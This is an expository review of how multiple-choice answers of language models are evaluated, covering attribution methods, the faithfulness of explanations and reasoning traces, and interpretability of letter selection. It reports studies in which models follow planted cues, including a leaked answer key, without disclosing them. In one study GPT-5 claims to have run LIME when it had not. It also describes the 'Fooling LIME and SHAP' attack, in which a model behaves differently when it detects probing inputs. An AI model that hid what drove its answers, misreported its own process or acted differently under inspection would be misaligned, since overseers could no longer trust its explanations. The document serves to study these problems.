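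The thesis reports no scores for the MMLU heatmaps, but it evaluates the method on other prompts. For "What is the meaning of life?", the linear formula accounted for about 70% of the weighted variation in the replies of three models. Adding a few meaningless symbols to the end of a prompt changed the attributions noticeably, with an average overlap of 0.62 for OpenAI's model and 0.44 for Claude, where 1 would mean no change. The attributions matched a hand-made list of key words fairly well (0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance). This measures agreement with what a person expects to matter, so a correct heatmap would score badly if the model used an unexpected cue.

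In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network on a model's prompts and replies. The network then estimates which sentences of a prompt influenced a reply, without further queries to the model. They describe the results as observational rather than causal. They tested the method on conversational answers and biographies.

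### Credit for the letter B

Attribution can also give most of the credit to words that contain no information about the options. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper later revised, Mohammadi (2024) asked models to choose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Each model had to answer A or B, and the Shapley values divided the log-odds of its answer, log(p(A) / p(B)), among 49 pieces of the prompt.

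For Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit. The most influential piece was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer with A or B. Across 16 versions of the question, the prices and times received a median of 8.6% of the credit for Muse Glimmer, and the highest median among four models was 37.7%.

A high score for "B" does not necessarily indicate a fault in the model. As Mohammadi notes, the question needs an instruction, and a model that never sees the letter B has little reason to answer with it. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the labels and the word "Answer:" would probably receive credit for the same reason. The scores do not separate what makes the model answer with a letter from what makes it prefer one option.

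Low scores can also mislead. Adding a sentence that said only that the respondent was a consumer lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about one half, yet that sentence received about 1% of the credit. It changed how the model responded to the flights, an effect that its own score understates.

Scores also depend on what, if anything, replaces a missing word, as Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains. In Mohammadi's tests of Qwen 3.8 27B, the prices and times had a median share of 19.1% of the credit when a placeholder replaced each missing word. With other replacements, or with probabilities instead of log-odds, the median ranged from 16.4% to 24.6%, so most of the credit still went to other parts of the prompt. Grouping words into larger pieces raised the share. A published score therefore needs to come with the list of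 pieces tested, the replacement used and the scale.

Even with all of these fixed, a result may hold for only one wording. Writing "costs only $200" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in the original prompt. Mohammadi tried the same change in 1,024 versions of the question with slightly different wording and formatting. It raised the probability of that choice in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

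### Prompts that nobody would write

Many of the prompts used to compute a Shapley or LIME score are missing so many words that they barely make sense. With half its words missing, the spoon question might read "Four alike in stand a of soup handle hot". A model's answer to that may be poor evidence of how it handles the complete question. In Mohammadi's flight example, the effect of removing one price or travel time from the complete prompt was several times as large as that item's Shapley value, which also averages over versions where most of the other words are missing.

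Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how someone could exploit this. (SHAP is a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values.) They built classifiers that check whether an input looks like real data or like one of the altered inputs these methods create, then apply a biased rule to real data and a harmless rule to altered inputs. Because the explanation is based largely on the altered inputs, it can make the harmless rule look like the one used on real data. *SHLIME* (2025) tries to defend against this attack.

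Their classifiers worked on tables of data, but a language model could presumably detect missing words easily. A similar problem could arise even with an honest developer. A model might work through a complete exam question but guess when the text is garbled, and the scores would then mix the two behaviours.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. Their theorem concerns a tester who sees only the attribution scores for one input and wants to know how the model would behave if one feature of that input changed slightly. It applies under these conditions:

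- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- The method is also linear. If the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both this condition and the first.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the tester cares about.
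- The class of possible models is rich enough to include simple functions made of straight-line pieces, as ordinary neural networks are.

Let sensitivity be the chance that the tester detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee better results than chance.

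For example, with a single feature, the score is the model's output at the current value minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose the output is 0.5 everywhere near the current value, so small changes have no effect. If the baseline average is also 0.5, the score is 0. If the model behaves differently far from the current value and the baseline average is 0.2, the score is 0.3. The score therefore depends on the model's behaviour far from the current value, even when the tester asked only about its behaviour nearby.

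The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that the scores are always useless. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP was close to guessing in almost all of them. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but not on the images.

The theorem does not plainly cover the word-removal methods described here. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or missing has only two. The three invented models in the earlier table show a similar weakness on a small scale, since a score of 0.30 was compatible with a drop of 0.60, 0.30 or nothing when the question was removed.

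Direct tests avoid this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that querying the model at enough nearby inputs can answer such questions reliably, if the output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 queries. Questions about a particular word can take far fewer. A tester can find out whether a model still picks steel without the word "soup" by deleting the word and comparing the answers to the two prompts, repeating each prompt if the replies vary. Attribution scores can help the tester choose which words to test.

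## Asking the model: explanations and reasoning traces

A tester can also ask the model why it chose an answer. This takes little effort, and reasoning models already write a trace before they answer. On the spoon item, a model might write that metals conduct heat better than wood, glass or plastic, and then choose steel. The physics is right, but the model may still have picked steel because it was the odd one out. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, so a sensible explanation can still be unfaithful.

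### Planting a cue

Testers rarely know what produced an answer, so they add a cause of their own and look for it in the explanation. A planted-cue test has four steps:

1. Send the item and record the answer.
2. Send it again with a cue that points to another option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep the items on which the model switches to that option.
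4. Check whether the explanation of the new answer acknowledges the cue.

disclosure rate = (switched answers whose explanation acknowledges the cue) / (all switched answers)

If the model switches from steel to wood and writes only about how wood holds heat, it has left out something that changed its answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested the effect of two cues on 13 difficult multiple-choice tasks. The first cue was that the correct answer to every solved example in the prompt was A. The second was a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer. The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, almost entirely because the models gave the answer the cue pointed to. Of 426 explanations that supported such answers, one mentioned the cue.

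The explanations often sounded reasonable. In one question, Claude had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. With ordinary examples, it explained "the eighteen" as the 18-yard box in soccer and answered correctly. When every example had the answer A, it explained that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football or golf, and chose A, "implausible".

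### Disclosure by reasoning models

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave reasoning models six types of cue on MMLU and GPQA questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete.

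Young then tested the same six types of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Every cue pointed to a wrong answer. One type only moved that answer to position A and rarely changed the model's choice. The table covers the other five types and gives two estimates of the disclosure rate.

| Cue | Switched answers | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Disclosure, phrase search plus three judges |
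|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

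The estimates differ because they measure different things. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other method used a phrase search to accept any trace with wording such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining traces to the three judge models. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion but then argues from physics passes the phrase search, but Claude may reject it. The professor cue therefore has the highest disclosure rate under the phrase-search method and the second lowest under Claude's classification. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the choice of classifier can change the estimate by up to 30 percentage points.

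With Claude as the judge, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong link to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit this time, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of a model, because it also depends on the wording of the cue and on the judge.

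How often a tester finds the cue acknowledged also depends on which text they read. A rough keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found the cue in 93.0% of the traces and 0.0% of the replies. Young takes this to suggest that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning, so the gap alone is weak evidence that models omit the cue selectively. Still, a tester who receives only the final reply will miss most disclosures.

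Some switches may have had nothing to do with the cue. Young ran each prompt once and recorded 650 switches in 5,976 runs with the "previous answer" cue. If 6% of answers would change when the original prompt was repeated, roughly the rate Ok and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Terra, and a third of those changes landed on the cued option, chance would account for about 120 of the 650 switches. In those runs, the cue would have had no influence for the traces to mention. The real number is probably lower because Young chose settings that reduce randomness. *CRoS* (2026), which uses planted cues to evaluate a training method, limits this problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to give the suggested wrong answer by chance.

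### Cues that the prompt doesn't spell out

Most planted cues are more obvious than the shortcuts in real benchmarks. In the spoon item, for example, steel is the only metal, but nothing in the text draws attention to this.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built a test set, FACE-Eval, to compare stated and unstated cues, though not on multiple-choice questions. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. Some prompts summarised the preference, and others contained raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The information was either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

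Gema and colleagues counted a trace only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it merely mentioned the preference. All 15 models stated this intention less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came from a tool. A separate check on 11 of the models showed that they could usually identify the preference from the raw material, so failure to understand it probably doesn't explain the difference.

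If multiple-choice items follow the same pattern, tests that plant cues as explicit sentences overestimate how often a trace would reveal a natural shortcut. A better test for MCQA would plant the kind of cue that benchmarks contain. For example, a tester could make one distractor longer and more detailed than the other options, find the items where this leads the model to choose that distractor, and check whether the trace mentions length.

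### When a trace leaves something out

An explanation can leave out a cause and still describe part of what happened. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-cue tests don't distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. They tested three small models on question sets that included ARC-Easy. At least 80% of the switched answers came with a trace that didn't mention the cue.

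They then replaced each of those traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases, the trace had affected the answer even though it omitted the cue. On the spoon item, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write an argument for wood, and the argument might then lead it to choose wood. A tester who read only the argument would see a real step in the process but not the opinion that had started it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that models can go on writing their reasoning long after the answer is settled.

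Zaman and Srivastava also sampled up to 128 traces per item and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue. With the professor cue and 16 traces, the estimate was almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra traces barely raised the estimate when the cue was an answer key in tags or a visual mark. They interpret the rise for the professor cue as a sign that many single traces were merely incomplete.

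But at least one of 16 traces can be likely to mention the cue even when each trace is unlikely to. If each trace independently mentions the cue with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Someone who read only one trace would still miss the cue 87% of the time. Sampling several traces is therefore useful when looking for causes, but it doesn't make the trace behind a given answer more trustworthy.

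### Reasoning models without the question

In the 2024 suite, models could often answer from the options alone, and the results suggested that they sometimes guessed the missing question. Reasoning traces offer another way to study this. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models from six families on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning first. The prompts contained no solved examples.

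Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full item (the paper's introduction gives 27), and it helped in 15 when they saw only the options. Even without the question, every model beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well on SuperGPQA without the question as with it when they answered directly. Reasoning widened the gap, which suggests that these models made more use of the question when reasoning.

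With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini produced much longer traces, but its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that the model approaches the items similarly however long it reasons. But longer traces also brought no significant gain on full items, so the result may be weak evidence about choices-only strategies in particular.

To find out what those strategies were, one author read 180 choices-only traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B, and sorted them by theme. A second author independently labelled 20 of them and agreed on 93% of the labels. They describe five strategies, and a trace could use several:

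| Strategy | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | One option is a well-known truth, such as that living things need energy |
| Eliminating options | An option is false because, for instance, spiders don't eat grass |
| Finding patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The question probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number in the list |

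The researchers also marked traces that didn't support their own answer, but these were rare. They regard only the shallow cues as clearly problematic, because the other four strategies use skills that a multiple-choice question normally tests, or skills beyond those. Whether a choices-only success is harmless still depends on the item. A model that eliminates false statements about biology is using knowledge of biology, but if three options are false regardless of the question, the item doesn't test understanding of the question.

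On ARC, traces with a shallow cue had about half the odds of reaching the gold answer. On MMLU, no strategy made a significant difference. The paper states that unsupported answers predicted failure on ARC, but the p-value in its regression is 0.067, above its significance threshold of 0.05.

In successful ARC traces that guessed a question, 83% of the guesses matched the original in meaning, compared with 9% in failed traces. On MMLU, the shares were 77% and 13%. In the 2024 study's selected successes, 42% of LLaMA-2's guesses matched. No guess repeated the original wording exactly, though Balepur and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models had seen the items in training.

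The gap between 83% and 9% is consistent with models inferring the question and then answering it, but it would also appear if they chose an answer first and then made up a question to fit. Suppose a model picks steel as the odd one out and then invents a question to which steel is the answer. That question will often match the original when steel is correct, and rarely when it isn't.

One published trace shows how hard it is to separate looking for the odd one out from guessing the question. The options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model first found two candidates for the odd one out, trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. It then thought of a question to suit each and chose trees because a question about renewable resources seemed more common. The guess about the question therefore decided between candidates that the search for an odd one out had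 produced. If the tester can edit the trace, one way to test the role of the guess is to replace the question about renewable resources with one about metals and see whether the answer changes to aluminium.

### What the three checks establish

Balepur and colleagues ran three checks before relying on the traces. The models passed all three, but each check is fairly easy.

The answers that models gave with and without reasoning agreed far more often than random choices would, so reasoning did not completely change the models' behaviour. But two unrelated methods can also agree more often than chance if both are fairly accurate. If each independently gets half of a set of four-option items right and spreads its errors evenly over the distractors, they will agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or 33% of items, instead of 25%. Agreement would be higher still if both methods found the same items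 easy. It is therefore weak evidence that a trace describes how the model answers when it doesn't write one.

In the second check, GPT-5 read each trace and predicted which option the model had picked. It was right more than 90% of the time, which shows that the traces lead to the stated answers. But the traces could still be rationalisations. Claude's argument about Wayne Rooney would pass this check easily because it clearly supports "implausible", even though the pattern in the examples had caused that answer.

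The third check was a small planted-cue test. The researchers altered 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly from the options alone. They duplicated the correct option, added a synonym of it, replaced the chosen option with nonsense such as "banana", or turned the correct option into a false statement. In every case, the model either switched its answer or mentioned the change.

This is evidence that the models don't routinely hide obvious oddities. With no failures in 42 items, the true failure rate for changes of this kind is probably below about 7%. But a model can pass by switching its answer without mentioning the change, and few models would still choose an option that had become "banana". The check also doesn't show whether a trace would reveal that the model had favoured an option for its length or style. Young's disclosure rates give some reason to doubt that it would,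 though they come from different models and cues.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these three measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. The tests don't measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects the process inside the model. A model could use one process to choose steel and another to write a matching explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

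One study ran eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks to see whether the tests at least agreed with one another. The tests included planting cues, cutting the reasoning trace short, inserting a mistake into it, rewording it and replacing it with dots. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, for example, the test counts the trace as unfaithful because the answer apparently didn't depend on it.

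The results varied widely. On one set of language-inference items, LLaMA 2-7B passed the planted-cue test 1% of the time, the inserted-mistake test 58% of the time, and a test that adds words to the input 65% of the time. GPT-2 passed the planted-cue test on every item and the inserted-mistake test on none. Its perfect score doesn't reflect good explanations, because GPT-2 hardly reacted to changes in its input, so the cue didn't change its answer and there was nothing to disclose.

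Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that comes somewhat closer to how a model uses its input. It calculates Shapley values for each input token twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compares the two sets:

CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance (contributions to the answer, contributions to the explanation)

A score of 1 means that the same tokens affected the answer and the explanation in the same proportions. If "hot" strongly affected the choice of steel but had little effect on the explanation, the score would be lower. The method needs token probabilities, and its inventors still describe it as a measure of self-consistency. Later work hasn't settled which measure to trust. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

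Balepur and colleagues accept that faithfulness is hard to prove and treat traces as "soft evidence" of how a model could have succeeded. The objection doesn't defeat this position, because even an incomplete trace can suggest a strategy worth testing. Their data give less support to the stronger claim that models use shallow cues only some of the time and use other strategies more often. That claim depends on how often each strategy appears in the traces. A model may follow a shallow cue while writing a plausible argument, so the count of shallow cues is best read as a rough minimum.

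### Turning an explanation into a test

A trace is more useful when readers can use it to predict how the model will behave on a changed item. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, which is the gold answer, and wrote that the other three belonged in a kitchen.

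If Gemini chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen, it should fail once the gold answer belongs there too. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, and Gemini chose the glass bottle, now describing that as the odd one out. The result supports the explanation, and the edited question is a better test item. But this is a single example, and the edit changed the gold answer itself as well as its relation to the other options. A cleaner test would keep the engine and replace the kitchen items with things found in a garage.

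*Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs* (Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis, 2024) makes a larger comparison between explanations and the effects of changing the input. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered questions about short texts and named the words that had helped. The researchers then removed parts of the texts to see which ones the answers needed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the named words and the needed parts was 0.653 for GPT-3.5 and 0.691 for GPT-4o. With only 62 questions, this difference is too small to conclude much from.

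How faithful an explanation is also depends on its type, and the best type varies by model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that, on the task of judging whether a text was positive or negative, Llama 2's explanations were most faithful when it rewrote the text to change its own answer, Mistral's when it listed important words, and Falcon 40B's when it blanked out the words it had relied on.

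The largest recent comparison comes from entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets. Each model had to answer yes or no, score the importance of every field or word, and propose a change to the records that would reverse its answer.

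To check the scores, they removed the fields rated most important first and measured how fast the model's performance fell. They summarised this as the area under the performance curve, where a lower figure is better because performance should fall faster when important information is removed. The models' own scores gave areas of 0.15 to 0.32, compared with less than 0.1 for methods that change the input repeatedly, some of them based on LIME. The models' proposed changes reversed the answer 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for the other methods.

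The comparison favours the methods that query the model repeatedly. One of them has a perfect success rate because it keeps searching until it finds a change that reverses the answer. The models had to predict which changes would reverse their own answers without testing any. Even so, their proposed changes failed in roughly a fifth to more than a third of cases, which limits how far a tester can rely on them.

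Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated the importance scores. GPT-5's replies usually said that it had run LIME and gave the formulas, although it had not run the many altered prompts that LIME requires. Some of its replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude's replies described a rule of thumb and said that it had not run the full method, while Llama's explanations differed between records. The study collected only 20 replies per model, but the results are a good reason not to accept a technical description of a model's reasoning just because it is detailed.

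The explanations were still useful for choosing which fields and words to test. Using them this way, Teofili and colleagues got results close to those of the full methods at up to a tenth of the cost.

The general lesson probably applies to MCQA, but the percentages don't. A program can cleanly remove a field from a record, but a question with missing words may stop making sense. Entity resolution also has only two answers, so if the model's answer changes, it can only change to the other one. With four options, the model would have to predict which of the other three it would switch to.

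A tester could still use the same approach on the spoon item. The model might predict that it would choose glass if the question were about a transparent spoon. The tester would then send that version in a new conversation, several times if the replies vary, and compare the choices with the prediction. This needs no answer key, because the prediction is only about what the model will choose.

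## Looking inside: how models compute the chosen letter

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its computation directly instead of relying on the model's explanations. Most of their work on multiple choice concerns the last part of that computation, in which the model converts the option it has selected into a letter.

### Layers, heads and the running state

Most language models are transformers. For each token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that serves as a running internal state (researchers call it the residual stream). The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every token's state:

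state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on each token separately, while the attention part brings in information from other tokens. It contains many attention heads. Each head gives every available token a weight and copies in a weighted mix of information from them. The weights come from comparing a query, computed from the current token's state, with a key computed from each of the other tokens' states:

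weight of token j ∝ exp(query · keyⱼ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in the query. A head "attends to" the tokens with the highest weights. In most models that write text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. The state at option A therefore contains nothing about option B.

After the last layer, the model converts the state of the prompt's final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends with "Answer: (", what the model has computed about the options must reach the state of that bracket before the model can output the right letter. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so any of 1,024 heads might move this information there.

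### Three methods and one easy item

To separate the choice of a letter from knowledge of the subject, Wiegreffe and colleagues built a task in which the prompt gives the answer away. An invented item of this kind would be:

> This mug is blue. What colour is this mug?
>
> (A) red
> (B) green
> (C) blue
> (D) white
>
> Answer: (

Every model tested could name the colour when given no options. A model that fails when given the options must therefore have trouble with the format, most likely with symbol binding.

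A linear probe tests whether the internal state contains a particular piece of information. Researchers record the state at the end of each option for many items, then fit a formula that predicts whether the option is correct:

p(correct) = σ(w · state + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and w and b are the fitted values. If the formula works on new items, the information is present in a simple form, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have picked up something other than correctness. On the mug item, for example, "blue" is both the correct option and the only one that appears earlier in the prompt.

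Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the mug item as shown, and again with blue at A. They then repeat the first run but replace the state at one layer with the state from the second run. If the answer changes from C to A, the copied state carried what determined the letter. Partial effects are measured as

share restored = (patched − receiving) / (supplying − receiving)

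where each term is the logit of A, the correct letter in the run that supplies the state. If that logit is 12 in the supplying run, 4 in the receiving run and 10 after patching, the share restored is 6/8, or 0.75.

Vocabulary projection takes the model's state at an earlier layer and applies the step that normally converts the final state into output. This gives the letter the model would output if it skipped the remaining layers. The method can miss a choice that is already present, because early layers may store it in a form that the final step cannot convert.

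### Letter heads in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a closed Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers needed a large model because the smaller versions could not reliably answer by letter. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give a letter and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options. The largest version scored 68% with letters and 65% with text. The smaller model apparently encoded some information that it could not use to choose the right letter.

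Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward blocks. Researchers measured how much each one directly raised the logit of the correct letter on six MMLU topics where the model did well. Thirty-two heads and 13 feed-forward blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these 45 components with those from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly gave that letter.

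The most interesting of these parts were "correct letter heads", which attend from the final token to the correct option's label and raise that letter's logit. They depend on other heads, called "content gatherers", which bring information from the correct option's text to the final token. On the mug item, a content gatherer would bring information from "blue" to the last bracket, and a correct letter head would use it to attend to C and copy that letter to the output. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes similar "select-and-copy" heads, which select a label by the meaning of its option rather than by its place in the list.

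Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the correct letter heads find the label using a general feature such as "third item in a list". They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions each, which preserved the heads' effect on ordinary items. With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect, so part of what it captures is specific to A, B, C and D. With the digits 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

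Other results were harder to explain. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter regardless of which answer was correct. Lieberum and colleagues call their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

### From a middle layer to a letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similarly small set of parts in open models. When they patched the final token's state in Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the model's chosen letter switched decisively at layer 24, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. Layer 24 was also the key layer on HellaSwag, where Olmo is much less accurate. This suggests the model produces the letter in much the same way for easy and hard questions, although the researchers patched only items it had answered correctly.

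Vocabulary projection detected the letter a little later, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29. The model therefore has the information that determines the answer before it represents the answer as a letter.

With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Olmo switched to the letters in the prompt at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. This first stage did not occur with the labels 1 to 4. In another test, the researchers changed the labels from letters to digits but kept the correct answer in the same place, and patching then pointed to layer 29 instead of layer 24. One explanation they offer is that layer 24 encodes the answer's place in the list and layer 29 encodes the label found there.

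Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested copies of Olmo's base model saved during training. Accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while some of these copies still did badly on the harder benchmarks. A low MMLU score from before this rise would be weak evidence of what the model knew, because the model could not yet handle the multiple-choice format.

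### The option first, the letter later

These studies mainly patched the final token, so they could miss anything the model had determined earlier in the prompt. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) also examined the line breaks after the options. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on science questions from ARC-Easy and a colour task like the mug item.

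One probe was trained to pick the winning option out of the four. In the middle layers, it could already do this from the state just after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". But in ordinary items the third option is always labelled C, so the probe may have learned to read either the option's position or its letter.

To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels and left the options in place. The mug item might become:

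> (D) red
> (A) green
> (B) blue
> (C) white

Blue is still third in the list, but its letter is now B. The probe was not retrained, and its predictions were scored once against the winner's place in the list and once against the winner's new letter.

| Where the probe reads the state | Scored against the place in the list | Scored against the new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the last option, middle layers | Accurate | Fails |
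| Just before the answer, late layers | Fails | Almost always right |

The models appear to choose an option first and find its letter later. The two layers Wiegreffe and colleagues identified in Olmo fit this account. Wong and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mueller and others that found evidence of an index for the correct option, which the model later converts into a label. Models may also link an option to its label by means other than its place in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a general study of how models retrieve paired items from a prompt, proposes that the model could find the group containing "blue" and return the label in that group, or follow a pointer directly to the label.

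Wong and colleagues then used patching to test whether the models use the information the probes read. They replaced only the part of the state that the winner probe reads. The probe can already read the winner just after the last option, but patching there had almost no effect on the answer, even when the winning option had moved. The effect rose sharply at the final bracket.

Patching at the individual options did have an effect. The researchers used another probe to score each option's correctness, and copied these scores between two versions of a question, with the labels or positions of two options swapped between versions. They matched the options by label in one test and by content in the other.

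| Share restored | Llama, labels exchanged | Llama, places exchanged | Qwen, labels exchanged | Qwen, places exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores matched by label | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Scores matched by content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the score is tied to the label, but there may be a simpler explanation. Suppose the correct answer is blue, which is at C in one version and A in the other. Matching by content gives blue the high score it already had, so little should change. Matching by label gives the high score to whichever wrong option is now at C, and the model moves towards C. On this reading, the experiment shows that both models use a mark of correctness attached to each option, whatever its label. This might also explain why changing the winner reading after the last option had so little effect, since later heads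 could still use the marks.

### Does the model mark the correct option?

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found similar marks in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal state down into features, which are patterns that tend to be active on a recognisable kind of text. They asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A "correct answer" feature was active on 1945 and caused the heads that pass on the letter B to attend to that option. The researchers could change the model's answer by suppressing the feature there and adding it to another option.

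This is causal evidence from a model that people actually used, but it comes from a single question and leaves out the step that matters most for interpreting a benchmark score. The team could see that the feature drew on information about 1945 and the end of the war, but they could not see the rest because their method could not break down part of the computation.

A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that marking the correct option as the model reads it cannot be the whole mechanism. If the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the model from doing this, because the question has not yet appeared. The post reports three combinations of Llama 3 models and tasks with at least 90% accuracy whether the question or the options came first. Nearly the same heads contributed directly to the letter in both orders, and the strongest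 ones were identical.

The argument from order is sound, but the evidence from the attention heads is weaker because the comparison covers only heads that affect the output directly. Two different processes could feed into those same heads. The author acknowledges this, and also that a model might use correctness marks when it can.

The causal mask also limits the strategies a model could use without the question. On the spoon item, the state at "wood" cannot encode that steel is the only metal, because steel comes later. Even at "steel", the model has not yet read "plastic". If a model picks the odd one out, it must finish comparing the options after the last one. A mark placed on each option as the model reads it could reflect that option's prior or a comparison with earlier options, but not a comparison of the whole set.

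### When the state and the answer disagree

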